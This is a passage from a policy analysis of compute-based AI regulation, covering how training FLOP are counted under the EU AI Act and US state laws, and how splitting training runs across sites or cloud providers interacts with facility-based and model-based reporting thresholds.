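Compute used to generate synthetic data does not count if the data is publicly accessible, because a developer may be unable to tell it from other public text. Under that wording, the developer in the example could have published its synthetic data before training on it, and the same model's total would have been 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the threshold. It is unclear whether the Commission would accept this.

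Excluding experiments is easier to defend. Researchers may run hundreds of small tests to find a better method, but only the knowledge they gain carries over into the final model. It would be hard to say how much of the compute for those tests to count toward any one model. The guidelines also exclude compute used to train auxiliary models, such as those that score answers in reinforcement learning, and larger models from which a smaller one learns. But if a developer builds on existing weights (parameters), the compute used to produce them counts.

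All of this applies to the 10²⁵ test. For the 10²³ criterion, which helps determine whether a model is general-purpose, a provider counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. A model can therefore have two different totals under the same guidelines.

### Estimating the total

A provider may use any estimation method that, in its best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. If it reports 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the true total should be between 1.4 and 2.6 × 10²⁵. A provider could honestly estimate 8 × 10²⁴ when the true total was 1.04 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold, and so not notify. The margin sets how accurate an estimate has to be but does not raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10²⁵, so a provider that finds out its estimate was too low still has to notify.

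The European Commission describes two methods. The first is based on hardware and uses the same relationship between speed and total as the opening section:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H the peak speed per chip and U the utilisation. In one of the guidelines' examples, a language model took 370,000 hours of H100 time, counting an hour on one chip as one hour. That is N × L, once converted to seconds. With a peak speed of 989 teraFLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the sum is:

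370,000 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP

Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP at the same utilisation would take about 5.6 million H100-hours, or 23 days on 10,000 chips.

Utilisation is the term most likely to be wrong. At the 30% utilisation that Epoch AI assumes, the example comes to 4.0 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 40% lower. A wrong guess at utilisation can therefore be enough to put a provider's estimate outside the 30% margin, so providers need to measure it.

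The choice of peak speed matters much less here than in the US cluster rule. The guidelines count every operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers. If a provider uses a chip's 8-bit peak instead of its 16-bit peak, H doubles. But utilisation is a share of that peak, so U halves for the same work, and the result is unchanged as long as the provider uses the same peak for both.

To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and calculates them again later. The guidelines also exclude this recalculation. A utilisation figure that included it could be too high by as much as a third.

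The second method ignores the hardware and works from the design of the model. For many large language models the guidelines give an approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the words or word fragments that the model processes in training. The six comes from the arithmetic for one parameter and one token. Running the model forwards takes a multiplication and an addition, and calculating the gradient takes about twice as much work again, so two operations plus four. The guidelines apply the formula to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens:

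6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹² ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

A token counts toward D each time the model processes it. Another model in the guidelines trained 164 times on the same 61 billion tokens, so its D is about 10 trillion.

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, to apply both methods to a model above the threshold. The model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the second method gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta also reported 30.84 million H100-hours and a utilisation of around 40%, so the first method gives 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The results differ by about 16%, well within the margin.

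The shortcut is unreliable for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters at a time. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Putting all the parameters into the formula gives 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times the EU threshold. Using only the active parameters gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the threshold. The lower figure is much closer to the actual compute, because the chips do no arithmetic on parameters that a token does not use. Under the guidelines, the formula applies only to "dense" models, which use all their parameters every time. For other models, providers are to multiply the number of training passes by the operations in each. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's research centre, also identifies complex designs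 as a difficulty and notes the need for standard methods.

The formula also omits synthetic data generation, so a provider has to calculate that compute separately. Generating text requires only forward passes, so it takes about two operations per parameter per token instead of six. A 200-billion-parameter model that generates a trillion tokens uses roughly 4 × 10²³ FLOP.

Neither formula includes location. N is the number of chips, while P and D describe the model and its data. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider calculates each period separately and adds the results. If it uses several types of chip, it averages their peak speeds, weighted by the number of each. Neither step depends on whether the chips are in one building or several. The guidelines' list of what to put in a notification does not include the sites.

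### Similar laws outside the EU

California, New York and South Korea have also adopted laws with thresholds based on a model's total training compute. All three set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, the same as in the revoked US order and ten times the EU's.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025), the governor signed the bill on 29 September 2025. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

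New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), now has the same definition almost word for word. The original version also required the compute to cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 and that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

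South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10²⁶ FLOP of cumulative training compute. To fall under the rule, a system must also meet the decree's conditions about how advanced and how risky it is.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the Commission; test the model, manage its risks and report serious incidents | 2 August 2025 (fines from 2 August 2026) |
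| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report when releasing the model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report when releasing the model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | At least 10²⁶ FLOP, plus other conditions | Manage risks throughout the system's life and submit the results to the science ministry | 22 January 2026 |

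The American state laws impose further duties on developers with annual revenues above $500 million, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

In California, a company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model intending to use enough compute to cross the threshold, but it does not have to tell the state. Its first routine disclosure about the model is a report at release, which does not have to state the compute used. The state could therefore know much less about a training run in progress than the European Commission does.

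California's law covers models that never reach the public. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own frontier models internally. These are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. New York has a similar rule. EU coverage of unreleased models is much less certain because the EU's definition of a provider depends on placing a model on the market.

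The totals may not be comparable either. Neither American text mentions synthetic data. Both list what the total "shall include", which leaves room for other things, but a developer could reasonably conclude that compute used to generate data does not count. In the EU, that compute clearly counts if the data is private. A model could therefore be above 10²⁶ FLOP by the Commission's method and below it by California's.

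The laws also differ in how easily the threshold can change. The Commission can amend the EU threshold, and the South Korean government can amend its decree. In California, lawmakers dropped a plan to let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covers. According to a California Assembly analysis, the state's technology department will instead recommend changes each year, and the legislature can then decide whether to act on them.

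### How many models are above the thresholds

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how many models have passed 10²⁵ FLOP, because many developers no longer publish their training compute. Researchers estimate it from what is known about a model's size, its data or the chips used to train it, using much the same two methods as the guidelines. By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP from 12 developers, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023. It estimated that only a handful exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, including xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4.

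Those counts are a year and a half old, and the numbers are certainly higher now. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 would exceed 10²⁶. If the forecast is roughly right, a 10²⁶ threshold will soon cover more models than the EU's threshold did in mid-2025.

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. Even a complete list would not show how many models exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, because it would include designated models below the threshold and omit models above it whose providers had successfully contested the presumption.

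## What each rule says about a run split across sites

Splitting a training run across sites can take it out of a facility-based rule, but the run still counts in full under a model-based one. A facility-based rule compares each site's peak speed with a limit, one site at a time. If P₁, P₂ and so on are the sites' peak speeds in FLOP/s and L is the limit, someone has to report only if:

P₁ ≥ L, or P₂ ≥ L, or P₃ ≥ L, and so on

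A model-based rule adds up the work that all the sites do over the whole of training:

C = (P₁ × U₁ × T₁) + (P₂ × U₂ × T₂) + (P₃ × U₃ × T₃) + …

C is the training compute, U is a site's utilisation and T is the number of seconds it spends on the run.

If a developer divides a cluster of speed P equally among n sites, each site has a speed of P/n, which is below the limit L when n is greater than P/L. Each term in the sum for C is then 1/n as large, but there are n terms instead of one, so C doesn't change.

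This argument assumes that the law treats the sites separately, that the sites can train one model together, and that training this way takes no less computation than training in one place. The first assumption depends on how the law is worded, and the other two are engineering questions.

### Four sites and 36 days

Take a developer that wants to train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It has four sites hundreds of kilometres apart, each with a peak speed of 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s in 16-bit numbers. That is about 40,000 H100s or 16,000 Blackwell Ultras per site. At a utilisation of 40%, roughly what Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B, the run takes:

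2 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 4 × 10¹⁹ × 0.4) ≈ 3.1 × 10⁶ seconds, or 36 days

Under the 2023 order, each site is a separate data center with 40% of the speed that made a cluster reportable, so nobody has to report any of them. Two sites of 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would also have stayed below the limit, but measuring their speed in a different number format could more easily have put them over it. With H100s, each of the four sites is below the limit even in 8-bit numbers. With Blackwell Ultras, the sites could count as over the limit, because NVIDIA's highest advertised figure for that chip, in 4-bit numbers with sparsity, gives each site 3.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

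Under the 2024 proposal, if the fibre between the four sites counts as data center networking of more than 300 Gbit/s, the sites are one cluster with 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, and the owner has to report it. Otherwise they are four clusters, each below the limit.

The run clearly exceeds both model-based thresholds. Each site contributes 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the total of 2 × 10²⁶ is twice the order's threshold for models and twenty times the EU's. Each site's share alone exceeds the EU threshold, so a developer who wrongly counted each site separately would still have to notify the European Commission. In the United States, the same mistake would put the model below the 10²⁶ threshold.

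| Arrangement | Total FLOP | Cluster under the 2023 order? | Cluster under the 2024 proposal? | Model above 10²⁶? | Model above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One campus of 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, 36 days | 2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Four sites of 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, 36 days | 2 × 10²⁶ | No | Depends on the links | Yes | Yes |
| One site of 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, 145 days | 2 × 10²⁶ | No | No | Yes | Yes |
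| Four sites of 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, 16 days | 9 × 10²⁵ | No | Depends on the links | No | Yes |

Either threshold was enough to trigger a report, so splitting the 36-day run would not have hidden it from the US government, as long as the model was the potentially dangerous, general-purpose kind that the order covered. The government would have missed only the separate report on the machines' location and speed.

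The government would have lost more information with the 16-day run. The owner would have had to report the cluster if all the chips had been on one campus, whatever the size of the model. But with the chips split across four sites, neither of the order's thresholds would have applied, and the government might have heard nothing. The EU's threshold covers the model either way, if the developer intends to put it on the EU market.

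### A smaller cluster can take longer

A cluster exactly at the order's threshold of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, running at peak speed, would reach the model threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in a million seconds, or 11.6 days. At 40% utilisation, it would take about 29 days.

Large training runs often last longer than that. *Agora*, for example, mentions hardware failures over 54 days of Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of only 5.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in that time.

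So the developer in the example could avoid the cluster rule without splitting the run at all. One of its four sites can do all the work in about 145 days:

2 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹ × 0.4) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds

The single site is too slow to be reportable under either text, so how each text treats fibre and campuses does not matter here. A cluster just below the limit could perform nearly 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year at the same utilisation, more than twice Epoch AI's implied figure for Grok 4.

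Waiting, though, means the developer gets its model 109 days later than with four sites. If better algorithms are equivalent to doubling the training budget every nine months, as the research cited earlier suggests, a competitor could by then match the model with about a quarter less compute. A developer mainly trying to avoid a report might accept the delay, but a company racing its rivals probably would not. The cluster rule limits only how fast a developer can train at a single site without reporting it, and splitting the run across sites removes that limit.

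### Can separate sites train one model?

Sites with fast enough links can train a model together, and developers of leading models already do this. Google's Gemini models are one example, and Kryś and colleagues also cite OpenAI's GPT-4.5, though the distances between its data centers are not public. Epoch AI mentions a test in which NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometres apart. With enough dedicated fibre, a developer could probably carry out the four-site run conventionally, pooling gradients across the sites at every step.

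A developer with slower links needs low-communication training. Many current methods build on DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. Each site starts with the same copy of the model and trains it separately on its own share of the data for, say, 100 steps. The sites then average their changes to each parameter and start the next round from the same updated copy.

Suppose one parameter starts the round at 1.00 and ends it at 0.90, 0.92, 0.94 and 0.96 at the four sites. The average movement is −0.07, so simple averaging would set the parameter to 0.93. DiLoCo also uses momentum, which takes account of the direction in which earlier rounds moved the parameter, and this gives much better models than simple averaging. The sites exchange data once in 100 steps instead of at every step, so they send about a hundredth as much.

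In the original method, the data still travels in bursts, and every site has to wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, describes a method that avoids both problems. It divides the chips into independent groups and the model into 24 pieces. At each step, every group sends one piece of its copy to a central program, called the syncer, and continues training while it waits for the updated piece. The syncer needs an update from only one group to proceed, but it usually waits briefly for the others. It gives more weight to groups that have processed more data. If a group fails, the others keep training, and the failed group later copies the current model from a working one.

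The team tested this on a 12-billion-parameter model with eight groups of chips in four regions of the United States. The links ran at 2 to 5 Gbit/s, according to *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google DeepMind's summary of the work. Training was about as fast as with all eight groups in the same data center, and more than 20 times faster than conventional training over the same links. The comparison with conventional training is unfair, as the team concedes, because a company planning a serious run would arrange for more bandwidth first.

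The finished models were about as good as conventionally trained ones. Douillard reports average benchmark scores of 64.1% for the new method and 64.4% for conventional training. The gap on text benchmarks also closed as the models grew. The new method scored 51.6% at 2 billion parameters, against 52.3% for conventional training, and 68.0% against 67.8% at 9 billion. But these models are small. One of the team's biggest experiments, with 5 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, used about 3 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1/6,000 of the compute in the four-site run.

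*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger run over much slower links. Up to 20 participants at a time, most with eight NVIDIA B200 chips each, trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet. They could download at no more than 500 megabits per second and upload at no more than 110. In each round, they trained for 20 minutes and then took about 70 seconds to exchange updates, so the chips were training for 94.5% of the time.

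To make the updates small enough, each participant sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, rounded to two bits each, which made the updates more than 146 times smaller. It saved the rest to add to the next round's changes. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's similarly sized Llama 2. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6% against 84.3%. Since Llama 2 dates from 2023 and Meta used different data, the scores show that the method works but not how much it lowers the model's quality.

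The Covenant run used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is about a twentieth of the EU threshold and a four-hundredth of the four-site run's compute. At the pace its figures imply, the participants would need about 90 years to perform 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

These methods can also be fragile. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports an experiment in which chips kept training while updates were in transit, as in an earlier DiLoCo variant, but the model wasn't divided into pieces as it was in that variant. With 1.5 billion parameters, training broke down after about 900 steps under one group of settings and about 500 under another. Low-communication training may well work for a frontier model, but that is an extrapolation from runs hundreds or thousands of times smaller. The four-site example doesn't need low-communication training, since a rich developer can pay for the fibre.

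Splitting also makes small clusters more important to a regulator. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) estimates that Europe had operational AI chips equivalent to about 123,000 H100s at the beginning of 2026. Their combined peak speed at 16-bit precision is about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, barely above the US order's limit for one cluster. The chips are spread across clusters that are each too small for frontier work, so a similar European rule might well have produced no reports. Yet a single run using all of them at 40% utilisation would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in under three days and 10²⁶ FLOP in about 24 days.

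Splitting a run across volunteers' computers is a more extreme case. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers a training network that matches the peak speed of Folding@home, a volunteer protein-simulation project. The network could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, twice the EU threshold, and no participant would need a large cluster. Epoch AI doubts that training over the internet will catch up with the leading companies this decade.

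### Idle chips and extra training

Low-communication training doesn't reduce the amount of computation that a model needs, as Kryś and colleagues point out. The EU's approximation for dense models, six operations per parameter per token, shows why. Suppose the model in the example has a trillion parameters and trains on 33 trillion tokens. Each site works with all the parameters but only a quarter of the tokens:

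4 × (6 × 10¹² × 8.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Combining the sites' updates adds very little. Google's syncer runs on ordinary processors, without any AI chips.

Splitting a run can still waste computing power, and the effect on the model's total depends on how the power is wasted. If chips sit idle while they wait for the network, utilisation falls and the run takes longer. At 32% utilisation instead of 40%, the four-site run would last 45 days instead of 36, but the total would still be 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

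The total does rise if the developer has to train for more steps. The copies at different sites diverge between exchanges, and the combined model may learn less from the same compute. From earlier experiments with DiLoCo, Epoch AI concludes that going from one site to eight is equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If this loss of efficiency grows steadily with each doubling of the number of sites, the factor for four sites is about 1.3. To make up for it, the developer would have to train for about 47 days and use 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

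Some developers would therefore trigger a model-based rule by splitting a run that would stay under the threshold at a single site. A model that needs 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP on one campus might need 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on four, which is above the US threshold. Google's newer results suggest that splitting can require much less extra compute than this.

Some wasted compute is hard to classify. In the Covenant run, an average of 24.4 participants submitted updates each round, but the system used updates from only 16.9 of them, partly to keep out poor or dishonest work. If the rejected participants did as much computing as the others, counting their work would raise the model's total by about 44%. The EU's general rule covers compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, which suggests leaving out the rejected updates. But the guidelines also include compute spent on synthetic data that the developer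 later discards.

Dividing the chips into independent groups can also save time. In conventional training, one broken chip can stop the whole run. The Google team simulated 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year. With eight independent groups, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for conventional training, even though the conventional software could drop broken chips and continue. Spending more of the time on useful work shortens the run without reducing its total compute.

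### Bandwidth as a test for one cluster

Under the 2024 proposal, sites do not count as one cluster if the link between them is too slow, but they can still train a model together using low-communication methods, as the earlier calculation for 200 Gbit/s showed. Conventional training needs much faster links. Because the model in its 23-site run had 72 trillion parameters, Epoch AI assumed six million Gbit/s between neighbouring sites, 20,000 times the proposal's threshold.

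*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* compares the two approaches in a simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model trained across eight data centers, with five-second training steps. The table shows the link speed needed to keep the chips computing 95% of the time. The right-hand column gives the results scaled up to a trillion parameters, assuming the required speed grows in proportion to model size.

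| Method | 5 billion parameters (Gbit/s) | 1 trillion parameters (Gbit/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional training | 40 | 8,000 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 0.68 | 136 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo with updates rounded to 4 bits | 0.17 | 34 |

Conventional training of a trillion-parameter model needs links well above 300 Gbit/s, so whether the sites count as one cluster depends on the disputed points in the proposal. A developer using Decoupled DiLoCo could rent 200 Gbit/s links and avoid the dispute.

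If the proposal had kept the order's 100 Gbit/s figure, the developer would have had to round its updates to stay below it. A cloud company with faster links between its regions would gain nothing by using less of their capacity, because the definition depends on how the machines are connected, not how much data they exchange.

Lowering the figure would not solve the problem. Google's 12-billion-parameter run used links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, and the Covenant participants had 0.5 Gbit/s or less. A limit low enough to cover them would also count any two data centers with a 10 Gbit/s business internet connection as connected, even if they had never worked on the same model.

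## Combined tests and reports by cloud providers

The four-site run in the last section was still reportable in the United States because Executive Order 14110 required a report if either the model threshold or the cluster threshold was met. For foreign customers of American cloud companies, the order required a report only if both were met, so the same split would have avoided one.

### The order's test for foreign customers

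Section 4.2(c) directed the Commerce Department to propose regulations for companies that rent out computing power over the internet, known in American regulations as Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS) providers. These companies would have had to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could help with malicious hacking. Each report would have had to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Foreign firms that resold American cloud services would have had to report their own customers to the American provider, which would pass the reports on.

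A provider can hardly know whether a model will be good at hacking before anyone has trained it, so the order relied on technical conditions. The Secretary of Commerce was to choose them, and section 4.2(c)(iii) set an interim test. In the Federal Register text, a model counted if it "requires" more than 10²⁶ operations "and is trained on" a cluster that met the same location, network and speed conditions as the cluster rule.

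If C is the model's training compute and P is the peak speed of the fastest co-located cluster used to train it, the two arrangements were:

Developers and cluster owners: report if C > 10²⁶ **or** P ≥ 10²⁰

Cloud providers with foreign customers: report if C > 10²⁶ **and** P ≥ 10²⁰

A run must stay below both limits to avoid every report under the test in the first line, but staying below either one is enough under the test in the second. Splitting a run lowers P but leaves C unchanged, so it avoids a report under the second test but not the first. The table applies both tests to the earlier examples, assuming that a foreign customer rents all the machines from one American company.

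| Arrangement | Total FLOP | Model report, 4.2(b)(i) | Cluster report, 4.2(b)(ii) | Cloud provider's report, 4.2(c)(iii) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One campus of 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, 36 days | 2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One campus of 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, 16 days | 9 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes | No |
| Four sites of 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, 36 days | 2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | No | No |
| One site of 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, 145 days | 2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | No | No |

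In the third row, the developer has to report the run under 4.2(b)(i) but the cloud provider does not. The developer's duty is uncertain, however, because the developer is foreign. The order put the model reporting duty on "companies" without saying whether that included foreign ones, and BIS's September 2024 proposal limited the duty to "covered U.S. persons", which would have excluded a foreign company that rented American machines from abroad. Without a report from the cloud provider, the government might then have had no notice of the run.

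The test is less clear when only one of the sites is large. Suppose a customer trains a model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on two campuses, with capacities of 1.5 × 10²⁰ and 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The model needs more than 10²⁶ operations and one of its clusters is over the limit, so the run seems to satisfy the wording of the test. But Zach Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note for the law firm Fenwick, reads the test as applying only if the single data center itself performs the 10²⁶ operations. The larger campus performs about 8.6 × 10²⁵, so on that reading the run is not covered.

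The order gave no reason for joining the two conditions. It was probably meant to keep reporting manageable for providers, which know the size of their own clusters but have to guess how much compute a customer's model will need in total. With the cluster condition, they would have to guess only about the few customers renting very large clusters. But a customer can avoid a combined test by avoiding either condition, whichever is easier.

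No provider ever had to apply this test, because the order only told Commerce to propose regulations and Commerce never made them final.

### The January 2024 proposal

The Bureau of Industry and Security published the proposed regulation, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), on 29 January 2024. It combined requirements from two executive orders. Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed in January 2021, called for cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Order 14110 added the reports on training runs and extended the identity checks to foreign resellers.

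Under the identity rules, a provider would collect each customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. It would also have to identify the "beneficial owners" of any company customer, meaning anyone who exercised substantial control over the company or owned at least 25% of it. Checking owners would have helped a provider detect a developer that split a training run across clusters rented through several shell companies, because the accounts would have different names but the same owner. Some commenters had told BIS in an earlier consultation that malicious customers were clever enough to get around identity checks.

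Under the rules on training runs, a provider would have to report a transaction if it had "knowledge" that the transaction could allow a foreign person to train a covered model. Knowledge included awareness of a high probability, and BIS could infer it from a provider's wilful avoidance of the facts, so a provider could not protect itself by refusing to ask. However, a provider that supplied a quarter of the compute for a run in good faith might have had no reason to suspect that the rest of the run was taking place elsewhere.

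BIS defined a covered model as one with the "technical conditions" of a dual-use foundation model, or other technical parameters of concern, along with capabilities that could aid hacking. The definition did not include the order's combined test, and the numbers would follow in a binding determination. As an example of a possible condition, BIS gave pre-training compute above a specified amount. Used alone, that condition would have been a model-based threshold, and splitting a run across sites would no longer have avoided it.

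According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services*, BIS also asked which warning signs should create a presumption that a foreign customer was training such a model. Renting several large clusters at once, with heavy traffic between them, would have been an obvious candidate.

Commerce does not appear to have finalized either the identity checks or the training reports. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws unrelated to the training paper *Agora*, lists the rule as proposed, based on a copy from March 2025. The revocation of order 14110 removed the legal basis for the training reports, but the basis for the identity checks, order 13984, still seems to be in place. A presidential notice in the Federal Register (2026), which extended the national emergency over cyberattacks,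 records that order 14110 was revoked but lists order 13984 without mentioning a revocation.

### California's SB 1047

California's legislature passed its own customer checks in SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The checks would have covered American customers as well as foreign ones.

The bill's definition of a computing cluster, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, used the order's figures for speed and networking but left out the requirement that a cluster be in a single data center. The version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed also lacked this requirement, months before BIS dropped it from its cluster definition. Sites with fast enough links could therefore have counted as one cluster, though the same doubt applies about whether long-distance fibre is "data center networking".

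The California bill would have required anyone operating such a cluster to have written procedures for customers who used enough compute to train a "covered model". These included assessing whether a prospective customer intended to train one. The National Law Review's summary of the bill described a covered model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

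The duty to check a customer thus depended on two conditions, since the operator needed a large enough cluster and the customer had to use enough of it. The four-site run shows how they would have worked together:

- If one company owned all four sites and connected them with fast links that counted as data center networking, it would have operated a cluster of 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The customer's 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have triggered the checks.
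- If the same company's sites had only slow links, none of them would have been a cluster under the bill, and the company would have had no duty to check anyone.
- If the customer instead rented from four companies, each with a cluster above the limit, all four would have been covered. But each would have supplied only 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, half of what a covered model required, so none would have had to check the customer.

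The $100 million condition made the definition of a covered model a combined test too, but developers could not avoid it by splitting a run across sites. Neither the compute condition nor the cost condition measured a site, and splitting a run does not make it cheaper. Falling prices, however, could have left some models above the compute limit outside the definition. At 40% utilisation, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100 chip-hours, so a model just above the limit would have cost less than $100 million once the price fell below about $1.42 per chip-hour. Harned cites an estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that such a model would cost $70 million to $100 million.

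California's later law, SB 53, does not require cluster operators to check their customers.

### When each provider sees only its own share

A better definition of "cluster" cannot solve the problem of a customer splitting a run among cloud providers, because even a purely model-based rule depends on someone knowing the model's total training compute. The developer knows the total, but each provider knows only its own share. If a customer divides a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP equally among four providers, each can truthfully report that it supplied less than 10²⁶.

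Splitting a training run across cloud providers resembles breaking up a large cash deposit to stay under a bank's reporting limit. Cloud identity checks are modelled on banking rules, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) identifies coordination between providers as the weak point of these checks. A customer turned away by one provider can divide the work among others, including providers in other countries. Each provider's billing records already show chip-hours, power use and network traffic, but only for its own customers.

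One partial remedy is to flag customers before they reach the threshold. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in which providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of the legal limit, without looking at the customer's data or code. With a warning at a quarter of 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 17.5 million H100-hours, all four providers in the example would notice their customer. The customer would need at least nine providers to stay below the warning level. A lower warning level would force the customer to use more providers, but it would also flag more companies doing nothing reportable.

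Chip-hours alone do not show whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one. Software can often distinguish the two by power use and network traffic. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But nobody has systematically tested them against customers trying to disguise their work, and they become less accurate when a run is spread across providers.

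Dean Ball, who writes the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, saw splitting as a reason to doubt the whole approach. In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written in late 2024, Ball notes that checking every data center customer would be a massive burden, so legislators limit the checks to large customers and define "large" by compute. Ball argues that this definition reveals how to avoid the checks, since a customer can divide a run into pieces that are each too small to count at any one facility. Three or four pieces might be enough. Ball was not worried that OpenAI or another leading company would do this, but thought that someone else might.

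Ball wrote in 2024 that it was unclear whether a developer could train one model in data centers owned by different companies, or on a mixture of chips. The Covenant run has since shown that training across hardware with different owners is possible, but only far below frontier scale.

The argument is strongest against limits that apply to each facility separately. A provider can add up a customer's compute use across all its sites. The customer then can't avoid the limit by splitting work among those sites, and would have to split it among different companies.

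Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* presents the case that this is manageable, drawing on Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who both study how to govern computing power. They point out that only about a dozen companies own enough compute for a frontier model, even when each company's sites are counted together. A government could track those companies' chip purchases, and the cloud providers among them already know who rents on a large scale. If providers shared this information through a government programme, a customer could not hide a run by dividing it among them.

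This answer works well for a developer that owns its chips or rents them from one company, but less well for a customer who rents from several. The dozen companies are those that could each supply a whole frontier run, but a customer who splits a run can also use smaller providers. The four-site run uses about 160,000 H100s, which could be rented as 20,000 from each of eight providers. The more providers the customer uses, the more companies have to share their records.

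Sharing would also depend on reliable identities. If a customer rents through a different shell company each time, the providers may find no name in common when they compare their lists. The identity half of the 2024 proposal, which included a rule on beneficial owners, would have supplied much of what such a programme needs.

Transformer cautions that if developers do more of their training through reinforcement learning, they will find it easier to use scattered machines with ordinary connections, because chips need to exchange updates less often than in pre-training. A provider could also easily mistake the model's many practice attempts for ordinary use of a finished model. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told the publication that the effects of this shift were highly uncertain.

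### What US law now asks of cloud providers

No federal rule in force appears to require American cloud providers to report a foreign customer's training run because of its size. The current rules are export controls, and they depend mainly on where the customer is headquartered.

Until November 2026, even these were limited. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explained in July that a data center could generally sell computing time to a company that was not allowed to buy the chips. According to the research firm Kharon, however, BIS had warned in May 2025 that cloud services used to train models for Chinese companies might need a licence if the provider knew of a link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

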